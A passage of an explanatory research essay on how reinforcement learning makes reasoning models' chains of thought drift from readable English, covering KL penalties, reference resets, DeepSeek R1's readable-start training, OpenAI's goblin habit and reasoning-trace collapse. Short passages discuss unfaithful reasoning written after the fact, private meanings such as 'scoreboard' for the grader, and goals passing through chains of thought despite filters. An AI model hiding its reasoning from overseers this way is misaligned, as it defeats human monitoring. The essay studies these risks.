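Researchers can test the strange words more directly by giving the model a finished CoT and measuring how often it then answers correctly. An informal experiment did this with QwQ, using GPT-4o to rate the CoTs' legibility. Among CoTs of similar length, legibility made no clear difference. Without controlling for length, less legible CoTs led to more correct answers. They must have tended to be longer, and longer CoTs led to more correct answers.

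This result is evidence, though not strong evidence, that strange text is no better than readable text in QwQ. Different judge models gave inconsistent scores, and some may have marked a CoT down for Chinese words that made sense in context. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes these limits of judge models and how hard it is to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models. Jose had earlier sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, though faulty hosting may have affected those results too.

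### Harmless residue

Jinnai's Japanese model opened 84.8% of its CoTs with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, a habit that looks like a leftover from training. During part of that training, a CoT had to be at least 10 tokens long to earn any reward, and Jinnai suggests that the model settled on this question as an easy way to reach the minimum. The question appeared in every CoT on AIME problems but in only 31% of those on a set of programming problems, perhaps because the training had reinforced it mainly in math and science. The explanation is plausible, but Jinnai didn't remove the question to see whether accuracy changed.

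Even a removal test needs a comparison with ordinary text, because models can do without much of that too. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer, and removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy. If deleting a strange passage also has little effect, the passage may still be as useful as the English around it.

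The same tests would be most informative on o3, but outsiders can't run them because OpenAI has published only samples of o3's reasoning. One commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours* would like someone to train a model to translate drifted CoTs back into ordinary language. OpenAI could then give o3 the original CoT, the translation, and a version with the strange passages removed. If o3 did equally well with the first two and worse with the third, the strange passages would be useful, but plain English could replace them.

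## How does a strong prior hold a model near human text, and does it hold in practice?

A strong prior can keep a model near human text in two ways. Developers can penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, as with the KL penalty in GRPO's full objective. Even without a penalty, training can only reward text the model itself writes, which at first is mostly ordinary language. In theory, the penalty sets an exact limit on drift as long as the reference model stays fixed. But several recent training runs used a penalty close to zero, updated the reference model during training, or had no penalty.

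### How the penalty limits drift

Write π(x) for the probability that the model in training gives to a text x, and π₀(x) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x) / π₀(x)) over the texts that the model in training writes. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the model writes more text that the reference model would rarely write. With a reward r(x), training tries to maximize

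average r(x) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The coefficient β is the price of moving away from the reference model.

To find the best possible π, define a new distribution

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x) / π₀(x)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(x) in the objective, π₀ cancels out and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

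Training can't change the first term. The second term is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. This result is old, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof.

So the ideal model takes each text's reference probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β) and rescales. For two styles of reasoning, this means

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in average reward / β)

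if training changes only how often the model uses each style. Suppose the reference model reasons strangely in 10% of its attempts, which is odds of 1 to 9. If both styles earn the same reward, the strange one stays at 10%. The penalty therefore helps against accidental residue, because it pulls an idle phrase back toward its original frequency after a run of lucky groups.

Now suppose the strange style succeeds 50% of the time and the plain one 40%, a difference in reward of 0.1. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the strange style by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 45%. Longer training would not raise it further, because the penalty would then increase by more than the reward.

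The limit depends heavily on β. The table keeps the difference of 0.1 and shows where the strange style ends up.

| β | Factor applied to the odds | If it starts at 10% | If it starts at one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.0001 | about 10⁴³⁴ | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

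### The prior as a demand for evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is proportional to its prior probability times how well it predicts that evidence. In the formula for π\*, the reference model is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) serves as the evidence, so the trained model is the reference model updated to account for the reward.

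In the example, the prior favors plain reasoning by 9 to 1 and the reward favors strange reasoning by 7.4 to 1, so plain reasoning remains slightly more likely. A reward difference of 0.11 would have made the two styles equally likely. If strange reasoning had started at a probability of one in a million, making them equally likely would have taken a difference of 0.69. Offsetting a prior about 100,000 times stronger therefore takes only about six times the reward difference.

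Korbak, Perez and Buckley wrote about training models to avoid offensive or otherwise unwanted text, not about reasoning. Their main concern was that without the penalty, the best policy is to write only the texts with the highest reward, or the same text every time if one scores higher than all the others. Better exploration doesn't prevent this, and neither does a reward that perfectly captures what people want. They cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code in which training on rewards made text less fluent, less varied or more repetitive.

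An outcome reward usually doesn't favor a single text, because clear and garbled CoTs can score equally well. Which kind the model writes then depends on the prior, which acts either through a penalty or through where training starts.

The Bayesian view doesn't tell a developer which β to use. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that it offers little guidance on such settings.

### What happens when the reference model moves

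Developers sometimes replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, which is called a reference reset. In the example, the new reference model would reason strangely in 45% of its attempts. If the strange style keeps its advantage in reward, the same amount of training would raise that share to 86%, and repeating the reset and training would raise it to 98%.

Each reset makes the previous stage's result the new prior, so training counts the same evidence again. Three stages with β = 0.05 have the same effect as one stage with β = 0.017. A fixed reference model therefore limits the model's total drift, while a moving one limits only its drift between resets.

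Repeated training on selected outputs works the same way, even without an explicit penalty. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed a loop in which a model generates several samples, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. People are more likely to pick samples with a higher reward. If they choose from a very large number of samples, t rounds of this loop are equivalent to training with a KL penalty and β = 1/t, so the equivalent penalty weakens with each round.

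As the rounds continue, the average reward approaches its maximum and the variation in reward disappears. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that mixing in data from a fixed source every round keeps the KL divergence bounded. In our example, if half of each round's data came from the original model, the strange style would settle at 49% instead of approaching 100%. Their experiments used simple synthetic data and small images, so the results for language models are theoretical.

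A follow-up, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), let people's preferences change along with the model. This resembles majority voting, where the model being trained sets its own target. The paper lists drifting preferences and a collapse in diversity as the risks, and again treats real data as the stabilizer. Its experiments covered both images and text, using the small language model GPT-2 for the text.

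### Chains of learners

A chain of learners can also return to its prior without any penalty or outside data. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models how a language changes as people learn it from one another. Each learner hears some utterances from the previous learner, uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible language is, and picks a language at random according to those probabilities. The learner then produces utterances for the next learner.

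They proved that the probability of speaking a given language converges to its prior probability, whatever language the first person spoke, as long as the chain can't get permanently stuck in one language. This is because the prior influences every generation, while the first person's speech is only one piece of evidence.

In a two-language version of their example, each learner has a prior of 90% for plain language and 10% for strange language. Each learner hears one utterance, which fits the speaker's language 95% of the time. If the first speaker uses strange language, the next learner has a 36% chance of speaking plainly. That chance rises to 70% after three generations and 89% after ten, and it approaches 90%.

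The proof assumes that utterances pass to the next learner without selection, so it doesn't show that a model trained on selected samples of its own text will return to human language, even though its prior came from human text. Suppose that in a large population, strange speakers' utterances succeed more often and so are 1.5 times as likely to reach a learner. The share of plain speakers then settles at 78% instead of 90%. If each learner hears three utterances from one speaker, the share settles at 15%, though without selection it would still settle at 90%. With more data, learners copy the speaker more accurately, so the prior corrects less in each generation and the effects of selection build up.

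Reasoning training passes far more than three utterances from one generation to the next. STaR at least gives every generation the same prior, because it restarts each round from the original model. GRPO keeps training the model it has just updated, so the prior changes too.

Neural networks are also far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that a chain of them can degenerate as the models gradually forget what the original data looked like.

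Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them to produce the next model. They scored the passages on how consistently sentences with similar meanings also had similar grammatical structures. In English, this score rose to 0.47 in the first three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they began with artificially regular text instead, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33.

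Restarting from the same base model wasn't enough to preserve this feature of human language, and neither was keeping a random 70% of the passages in each generation. Keeping the 70% that scored highest did preserve it. A larger model scored the passages by using them to answer questions, checking them for contradictions and judging how well their meaning survived a summary.

That filter tests whether another reader can use the text. We shouldn't expect an outcome reward to have the same effect, because it tests only whether a model can reach the right answer from its own CoT. The passages in this experiment also weren't CoTs, and nobody rewarded the models for solving problems.

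### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Another way to apply Bayes' rule is to treat the reasoning itself as the unknown. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, start from the idea that a published text is the compressed result of a longer thought process that readers never see. They call the text X and the hidden thoughts Z. The probability of both together is

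P(Z, X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z)

Once the text is known, the probability of a particular line of thought is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the text given that thought. A good candidate must therefore be a plausible thing to think and must make the text likely. Ruan and colleagues point out that a language model already provides a "strong prior" over thoughts written in natural language.

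The method, a form of expectation-maximization (a standard statistical method for problems with hidden variables), alternates between two steps. The model first writes several candidate thoughts for each piece of text and favors those that best explain the text. It then trains on the text with the chosen thoughts added. A model with 1.1 billion parameters kept improving for at least three rounds. In a separate test in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the thoughts, a model trained with them solved 25.4% of a set of competition math problems, compared with 5.7% for one trained on the raw text.

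The same formula applies to a reasoning model if X is the right answer to a problem and Z is the CoT. Suppose a plain CoT is 1,000 times as probable as a strange one before training, but the strange one makes the right answer twice as likely. After one round, the plain CoT is still 500 times as probable. If each round's result becomes the prior for the next, the two are about equally probable after ten rounds. The prior therefore protects readable reasoning very well in one round but much less over many, as happens when the reference model moves. Three rounds are too few to show much about long-term drift, and Ruan and colleagues studied prediction and problem solving rather than readability.

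Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Native Reasoning Models* that examples of human reasoning can carry human biases and limit a model's search for better strategies. They also treat reasoning as a hidden variable, but they train a base model without such examples. A CoT earns a reward only if it makes the known answer more probable than it would be with no reasoning. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the CoT. The base model's prior still favors human language at the start of training, so leaving out the examples weakens the human influence without removing it.

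### How much penalty do developers use?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, whose standard objective includes a KL penalty, and the model still mixed English with Chinese. Many later training methods omit this penalty. The most influential is *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* argues that the penalty makes sense when the aim is to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started. A model that learns to write long chains of thought may have to move much further, so *DAPO* calls the restriction "not necessary".

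The argument is somewhat persuasive, because the penalty applies to all unlikely text, whether or not people can read it. A base model rarely writes a long solution in which it doubts a step, goes back and tries another method. A penalty strong enough to prevent a private language would also make it harder to learn this kind of reasoning in English.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's version of the same model scored 47% after twice as many training steps. This doesn't show that removing the penalty helped, because the paper doesn't list that change among the techniques that raised the score from 30% to 50%.

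DAPO also loosened the cap on how much a token's probability can rise in one update, from 20% to 28%, so that rare tokens can become common more quickly. Another change, however, made gibberish easier to punish. Ordinary GRPO first averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt. The researchers noticed that very long attempts often contained gibberish and repeated words, which training could barely punish. They gave every token the same weight, which made the growth in response length healthier. But this also reinforces gibberish at full weight when a long attempt succeeds.

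Later work has followed DAPO in leaving out the penalty, including *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026). Meta also left it out when training its Code World Model, and gibberish returned in that model.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA kept the penalty, with β = 0.0001. They argue that the case for dropping it applies mainly to base models. Their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already write coherent CoTs, so it needed to change less.

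By the formula for the optimum, a penalty that small hardly limits a change that raises the reward. Even if the reference model reasoned in some strange style with a probability of only one in 10⁴⁰⁰, a reward advantage of 0.1 would be enough for that style to dominate. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1, so every difference in reward at least doubles.

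A small penalty can still affect training, because no real run reaches the theoretical optimum and many choices of wording barely affect the reward. NVIDIA compared ordinary GRPO with and without the penalty and found that the penalty helped keep the model's outputs varied, as measured by entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. It doesn't measure readability, since it can be high whether the model is choosing among many good English phrases or producing random tokens.

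NVIDIA also found that the KL penalty increasingly dominated as training went on, so the model's updates shrank. When progress stalled or performance fell, the researchers reset the reference model to a recent version of the model in training. The model recovered after one such reset, which followed a sharp drop in programming performance. But the researchers also reset the optimizer, the part of the training software that tracks recent updates, so we can't tell which reset helped. In a later stage, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping. The researchers dealt with this by penalizing responses that didn't end properly rather than relying on the KL penalty.

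These resets are sensible if the aim is to keep improving the model. But in the example, they allowed strange reasoning to go from 45% to 98%, because the reference model stopped representing the original way of writing. For the penalty to preserve readability, at least one reference has to stay fixed.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often changed little compared with stopping training once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point. The divergence is also harder to estimate for long CoTs, because a text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and an estimate from a single attempt gets noisier as the attempt gets longer. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) gives this as a reason not to use such a sum directly as a reward, though the aim there was to push two models apart.

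Researchers could test how well the penalty preserves readability by training the same reasoning model with several values of β, with and without resets, and then having people and a weaker model read the CoTs. Lazaridou and colleagues ran a similar test on image captions, where the penalty restored most of the lost fluency but less than half of the lost success with people.

### Staying close without a penalty

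Reinforcement learning has some tendency to keep a model near its starting point, even without a penalty for moving away. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples written by someone else. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. For the reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty.

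For the same gain on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less. How much a model forgot depended mainly on its KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits, and 71% in the language models.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, and on failures as well as successes. Either difference might matter, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the science questions to separate their effects.

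| | Learns from successes only | Also learns from failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model's own text** | Stayed close | Stayed close (GRPO) |
| **Text from elsewhere** | Moved further (supervised fine-tuning) | Moved further |

So learning from its own text kept the model close. At each step, training on that text can only make the model more or less likely to write something it already writes, while training on text from elsewhere can pull it toward something it would almost never have written.

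They also proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of training finds the model closest to the starting point among all those that are always right. Suppose we take the original model's attempts and throw away the wrong ones. The distribution of the remaining attempts has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution that contains only correct attempts.

In the earlier example, the model reasons strangely in 10% of its attempts, and strange reasoning succeeds 50% of the time while plain reasoning succeeds 40% of the time. After we remove every wrong attempt, strange reasoning makes up 12% of what is left. That is far below the 45% it reached with a fixed reference model and β = 0.05, even though there is now no penalty.

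The two results differ because they assume different things about what the model can learn. In the 45% case, the model could change only how often it used each style, and the success rates stayed at 50% and 40%, so it could earn more reward only by using the strange style more. In the 12% case, the model can also learn to avoid mistakes within each style. Once it is always right in both, neither style earns more reward and the shift stops. Resets wouldn't restart the shift, because there would be no difference in reward to drive it.

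Real training falls in between. We expect little pressure to change the language on problems that a model can master in plain English. The pressure lasts longer on problems that the model can't solve reliably, and developers tend to spend most of their training on those. The proof also assumes idealized training, whereas real updates depend on which answers happen to be sampled in each group, and this randomness can spread useless phrases.

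The evidence from *RL's Razor* is encouraging, but it comes from models of moderate size, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models. They also measured forgetting by performance on other tasks, not by the readability of CoTs. A model could keep all its old skills and still reason in odd phrases. DAPO's researchers, who trained a base model to write long CoTs, expected it to move far from its starting point. This is compatible with *RL's Razor*, because a model can stay closer to its starting point under RL than under supervised fine-tuning and still move far in a long enough run.

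### Does training add anything new?

If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses the kinds of reasoning it already has, it shouldn't be able to create a private language from nothing. Researchers have mainly debated whether it gives models new abilities, and *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that debate. Yue and colleagues found that a reasoning model beats its base model when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the base model overtakes it when each gets many. The base model could apparently already solve those problems, only less reliably. Other researchers have argued on theoretical grounds that training with outcome rewards can't take a model beyond what its base model is able to write.

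Matsutani and colleagues looked at the text of the CoTs as well as the answers. They sampled 256 responses to each problem from four 1.5-billion-parameter models and grouped responses with similar wording. The table gives the average number of groups per problem. The supervised model learned from DeepSeek-R1's CoTs, and NVIDIA trained it further with reinforcement learning to produce the model in the last row.

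| Model | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| Base model after reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| Base model after supervised training | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| The supervised model after reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of different ways models reached wrong answers. It usually reduced the number of ways they reached right answers too, and never increased it by much. Supervised training on another model's CoTs added many new ways of reaching right answers. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects from reasoning the model could already produce. But these counts can't show whether the remaining ways are the same as before, because the count would also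 fall if a model lost ten old ways of writing and gained three new ones.

NVIDIA's results also partly support the selection view. The largest improvement was on logic puzzles, where the average score rose by 54.8 points. The model had initially done poorly partly because it put its answers in the wrong format, even on easy arithmetic, and it learned the right format during training. On some harder kinds of puzzle it often made no meaningful progress, which the researchers attribute to missing skills or knowledge.

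A model's language could still move far from human text. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, but training can only reinforce what the model actually writes, and that changes as training goes on. Suppose a strange dialect differs from English by ten habits, and each habit appears in 1% of attempts once the previous one has become normal. The original model would write the full dialect about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so nobody would ever see it. Training could get there one habit at a time if each habit slightly increased the reward, because every step would only select from what the current model already writes.

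This is why the starting model is a better guide to the early part of a run than to the end of a long one. It makes sudden jumps into an unfamiliar language very unlikely. In Jinnai's experiment, for example, a model that almost never reasoned in Japanese didn't learn to in 15,000 steps. The starting model gives less protection against a series of small changes.

### What the penalty can't measure

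The penalty depends only on token probabilities, so a new meaning affects it only by changing how often words appear. Suppose a model begins to use "scoreboard" for whatever grades its answers. If it uses the word in sentences that are as likely under the reference model as the ones it wrote before, the penalty doesn't change.

If the word also becomes more common, the penalty increases slightly. Suppose "scoreboard" goes from one token in 10,000 to one in 2,000. Averaged over contexts, this adds about 4 to the KL divergence of a 10,000-token CoT. With β = 0.05, the model would lose about 0.2 in reward, which is a strong reason to avoid the word. With NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, it would lose 0.0004. The penalty would be the same if the model had started to write more about sports.

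A strong penalty for departing from a fixed reference model is therefore best at preventing unusual changes that bring no reward, such as stray foreign words and repeated phrases. It is weaker against changes that help the model earn reward, and weakest against new meanings for familiar words.

Staying close to human text also doesn't make a CoT faithful. The penalty and the outcome reward both depend only on what the model writes. If two models write the same CoTs and answers with the same probabilities, they get the same score, even if one works out its answers in the text and the other reaches them internally and writes the explanation afterward.

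## Does starting from readable examples keep later reasoning readable?

Developers often train a base model on readable worked examples before reinforcement learning. This cold start gives the model a strong prior for clear reasoning, but when DeepSeek tried it on a small model, the model's language still deteriorated during reinforcement learning. Developers can repeat the cold start for each new version, using filtered chains of thought from the previous one, but this can also pass on odd habits.

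### How DeepSeek made R1's readable examples

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a cold start because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek thinks R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

For its successor, R1, DeepSeek turned R1-Zero's own CoTs into readable examples:

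1. R1-Zero attempted thousands of problems, several times each.
2. DeepSeek kept the attempts that had correct answers and a readable format, using automatic rules to reject repetition and mixed languages.
3. People rewrote some of these CoTs in a natural, conversational style.
4. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote more of them in that style and translated any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question.
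5. People checked the results.

The examples therefore combined R1-Zero's reasoning with more readable wording. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, while R1 tends to write "I". DeepSeek made these changes mainly to please users, and it warns that such lifelike reasoning may lead people to trust the model too much. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the exact makeup of the examples remains unknown.

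### A reward for staying in one language

After the cold start, DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning and added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the CoT

DeepSeek rewards a chain of thought for the share of its words that are in the target language, so a 1,000-word English one that includes 50 Chinese words gets 0.95. DeepSeek adds this to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A correct attempt like this earns 1.95, while a wrong one entirely in English earns 1.

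Like a length penalty, the language reward has the most influence when all attempts at a problem are correct. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, 8 are in pure English, and the other 8 each score 0.95 for language. The pure English attempts then get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, even though their rewards differ by only 0.05.

The formula measures which language the words belong to, not whether they make sense. o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" would get the maximum score, and so would a CoT that used "scoreboard" to mean the grader.

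### The readable start didn't last by itself

DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, had the same cold-start data as R1. Without the reward, the model's language became gradually less consistent during reinforcement learning. With the reward, consistency stayed stable, while accuracy was about the same on math and slightly lower on programming. The often-repeated finding that consistent language lowers R1's accuracy comes from this smaller model.

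This is the most direct evidence that a cold start isn't enough, since the model began with readable examples and still drifted. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and language consistency was the only measure of readability. It is also not certain which examples the model learned from, because another part of the paper describes training models of this type on a later set of 800,000. DeepSeek filtered both sets for mixed languages, so the model started from readable examples either way.

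DeepSeek also found the main model's output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" after both the cold start and reinforcement learning with the language reward. The KL penalty could do little to keep the model close to its readable starting point, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

### Why comparing R1 with R1-Zero can't settle the question

R1 went through several more stages. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Nature version of the paper, reports accuracy after each one.

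| Version | Training | AIME 2024 (math) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Base model, then reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Dev1 | Base model, then cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Dev3 | Base model again, then 800,000 examples, most of them written by Dev2 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
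| R1 | Dev3, then more reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The finished R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming, slightly better on AIME, and worse on GPQA. Dev1 did much worse on AIME than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of cold-start examples.

DeepSeek didn't publish a readability score for each stage, so the table can't show which stage made the CoTs easier to read. The cold start, the language reward and the later examples could all have contributed. R1 also had less time to drift, because Dev3 started again from the base model. That left R1 with only 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning after its last readable examples, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero, which had no such examples.

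Outside measurements don't clearly show how much more readable R1 is than R1-Zero. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose's judge gave R1-Zero an average illegibility score of 4.59, only slightly worse than R1's, but faulty hosting had inflated R1's score. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 may reason in English when asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

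### How one model's reasoning becomes the next model's prior

Dev3 is an example of inheritance through text. DeepSeek had Dev2 attempt a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct CoTs, leaving out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then made Dev3 by training a fresh copy of the base model on these CoTs and about 200,000 other examples, roughly 4.3 billion tokens in all. Any private meaning a word had acquired in Dev2 could reach Dev3 only through the text that passed the filter.

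*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a similar cycle for models that reason about images as well as text. The developers removed examples with mixed languages or redundant thinking before the cold start. They also took useful reasoning patterns that had appeared during reinforcement learning and added them to the examples for later rounds.

After supervised fine-tuning, the new model uses an odd phrase roughly as often as the phrase appears in the examples, even if using it earns no reward.

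Suppose an odd phrase starts in 1% of CoTs, and each generation's reinforcement learning multiplies its odds by 5. If every new model learns from all of the previous model's CoTs, the phrase will appear in 5% of CoTs after one generation, 20% after two and 56% after three. Removing 80% of the affected CoTs between generations would cancel the growth. Removing half would only slow it, and the phrase would still reach 24% after three generations.

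Filtering also works much better while a habit is rare. If 99% of a model's CoTs contain some odd phrase and a filter removes 90% of those CoTs, 91% of the remaining ones still contain the phrase.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a case of this kind, though it covers ChatGPT's responses rather than CoTs. It explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

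Nerdy, a playful personality that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared responses to the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

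OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of creatures increased in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then used text from its models as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. It found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

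OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to discourage such mentions.

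The evidence for the reward's role is strong because OpenAI compared responses to the same problems. It is less clear how much the reused text contributed, since the habit had already spread beyond the Nerdy prompt during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

A similar habit in a CoT could be harder to catch. Users complained about ChatGPT's verbal tics, but they don't see the raw CoTs of OpenAI's models.

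### Did the GPT-5 models inherit o3's vocabulary?

1a3orn suspects that OpenAI saved time by training the GPT-5 models on chains of thought from o3. This would explain why the newer models use some of o3's odd words. If the models had drifted separately and at random, they would probably have ended up with different odd words.

A shared base model could also explain the overlap, if it made the same words slightly more likely in each model and similar training then amplified them. The goblin case makes inheritance more plausible, because OpenAI reused model-written text to train a later model. But it doesn't show that OpenAI reused o3's CoTs.

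OpenAI could test the conjecture by searching GPT-5's fine-tuning data for the words o3 uses unusually often, and by counting those words in GPT-5's first chains of thought from reinforcement learning. The words should be common from the start if GPT-5 inherited them, and rare at first but more common later if they emerged during reinforcement learning.

One commenter asks why OpenAI wouldn't filter o3's chains of thought for legibility before reusing them, as Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed. The commenter suggests that OpenAI may have tried but couldn't get a perfectly clean set, because almost every chain contains something odd. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI filtered lightly and was wary of doing more.

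Another option is to rewrite the CoTs, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's. This keeps the useful reasoning but depends on understanding the original. Someone who rewrites a CoT full of "illusions" has to guess what the word means each time, and a wrong guess would produce a clear sentence that doesn't match the original reasoning.

Even a good legibility filter removes only what is hard to read, so a model trained on the remaining examples could learn to reason in readable English and still inherit an unwanted tendency. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites evidence that goals and values can pass to a new model through chains of thought, even when developers filter against some of those goals.

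### Losing the reasoning altogether

Later fine-tuning can also make a model stop writing out its reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four 7- or 8-billion-parameter reasoning models on chemistry questions. Each example had a short explanation and an answer but no separate reasoning section.

The examples came in two formats, one with an empty reasoning block before the response and one without the block. The table shows how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty reasoning section after fine-tuning.

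| Model | Chemistry, empty block | Chemistry, no block | School math, empty block | School math, no block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 60% | Above 60% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | 0% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 71% | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Olmo-3-7B | About 60% | About 60% | 80% | 45% |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing reasoning sections for chemistry questions, but their accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the training had gone well.

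On school math, Qwen3-8B trained with empty blocks got 80% of answers right overall and 98% when it wrote a complete reasoning section, so its accuracy must have been about 53% the rest of the time. The model could still reason well but did so less often, although it may also have skipped the reasoning more often on problems that were hard for it.

In the empty-block version, fine-tuning rewards the model for copying every token in the example, so it learns to open the reasoning block and close it immediately. When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty block from the training signal, Llama-R1-8B kept its reasoning on 62% of chemistry questions. That was better than its complete collapse without a block, but lower than the 71% it kept with ordinary training on empty blocks. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept much more of their reasoning on chemistry and nearly all of it on math and programming.

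Training on reasoning written by GPT-5-mini worked even better for Llama-R1-8B, which then reasoned almost every time. But Olmo-3-7B, trained the same way, completed its reasoning on only 22% of school math problems. In most of the other cases, it started the reasoning section but didn't finish it. So training on readable examples from another model is not a reliable fix.

These results show whether a reasoning section is present, not whether people can read it. The chemistry examples also contained explanations, so a model that left its reasoning section empty may still have written out some reasoning in its response. Even so, about 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning removed a habit that earlier training had established. Companies that adapt open models to their own data could easily do the same by accident.

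### How to test the durability of a readable start

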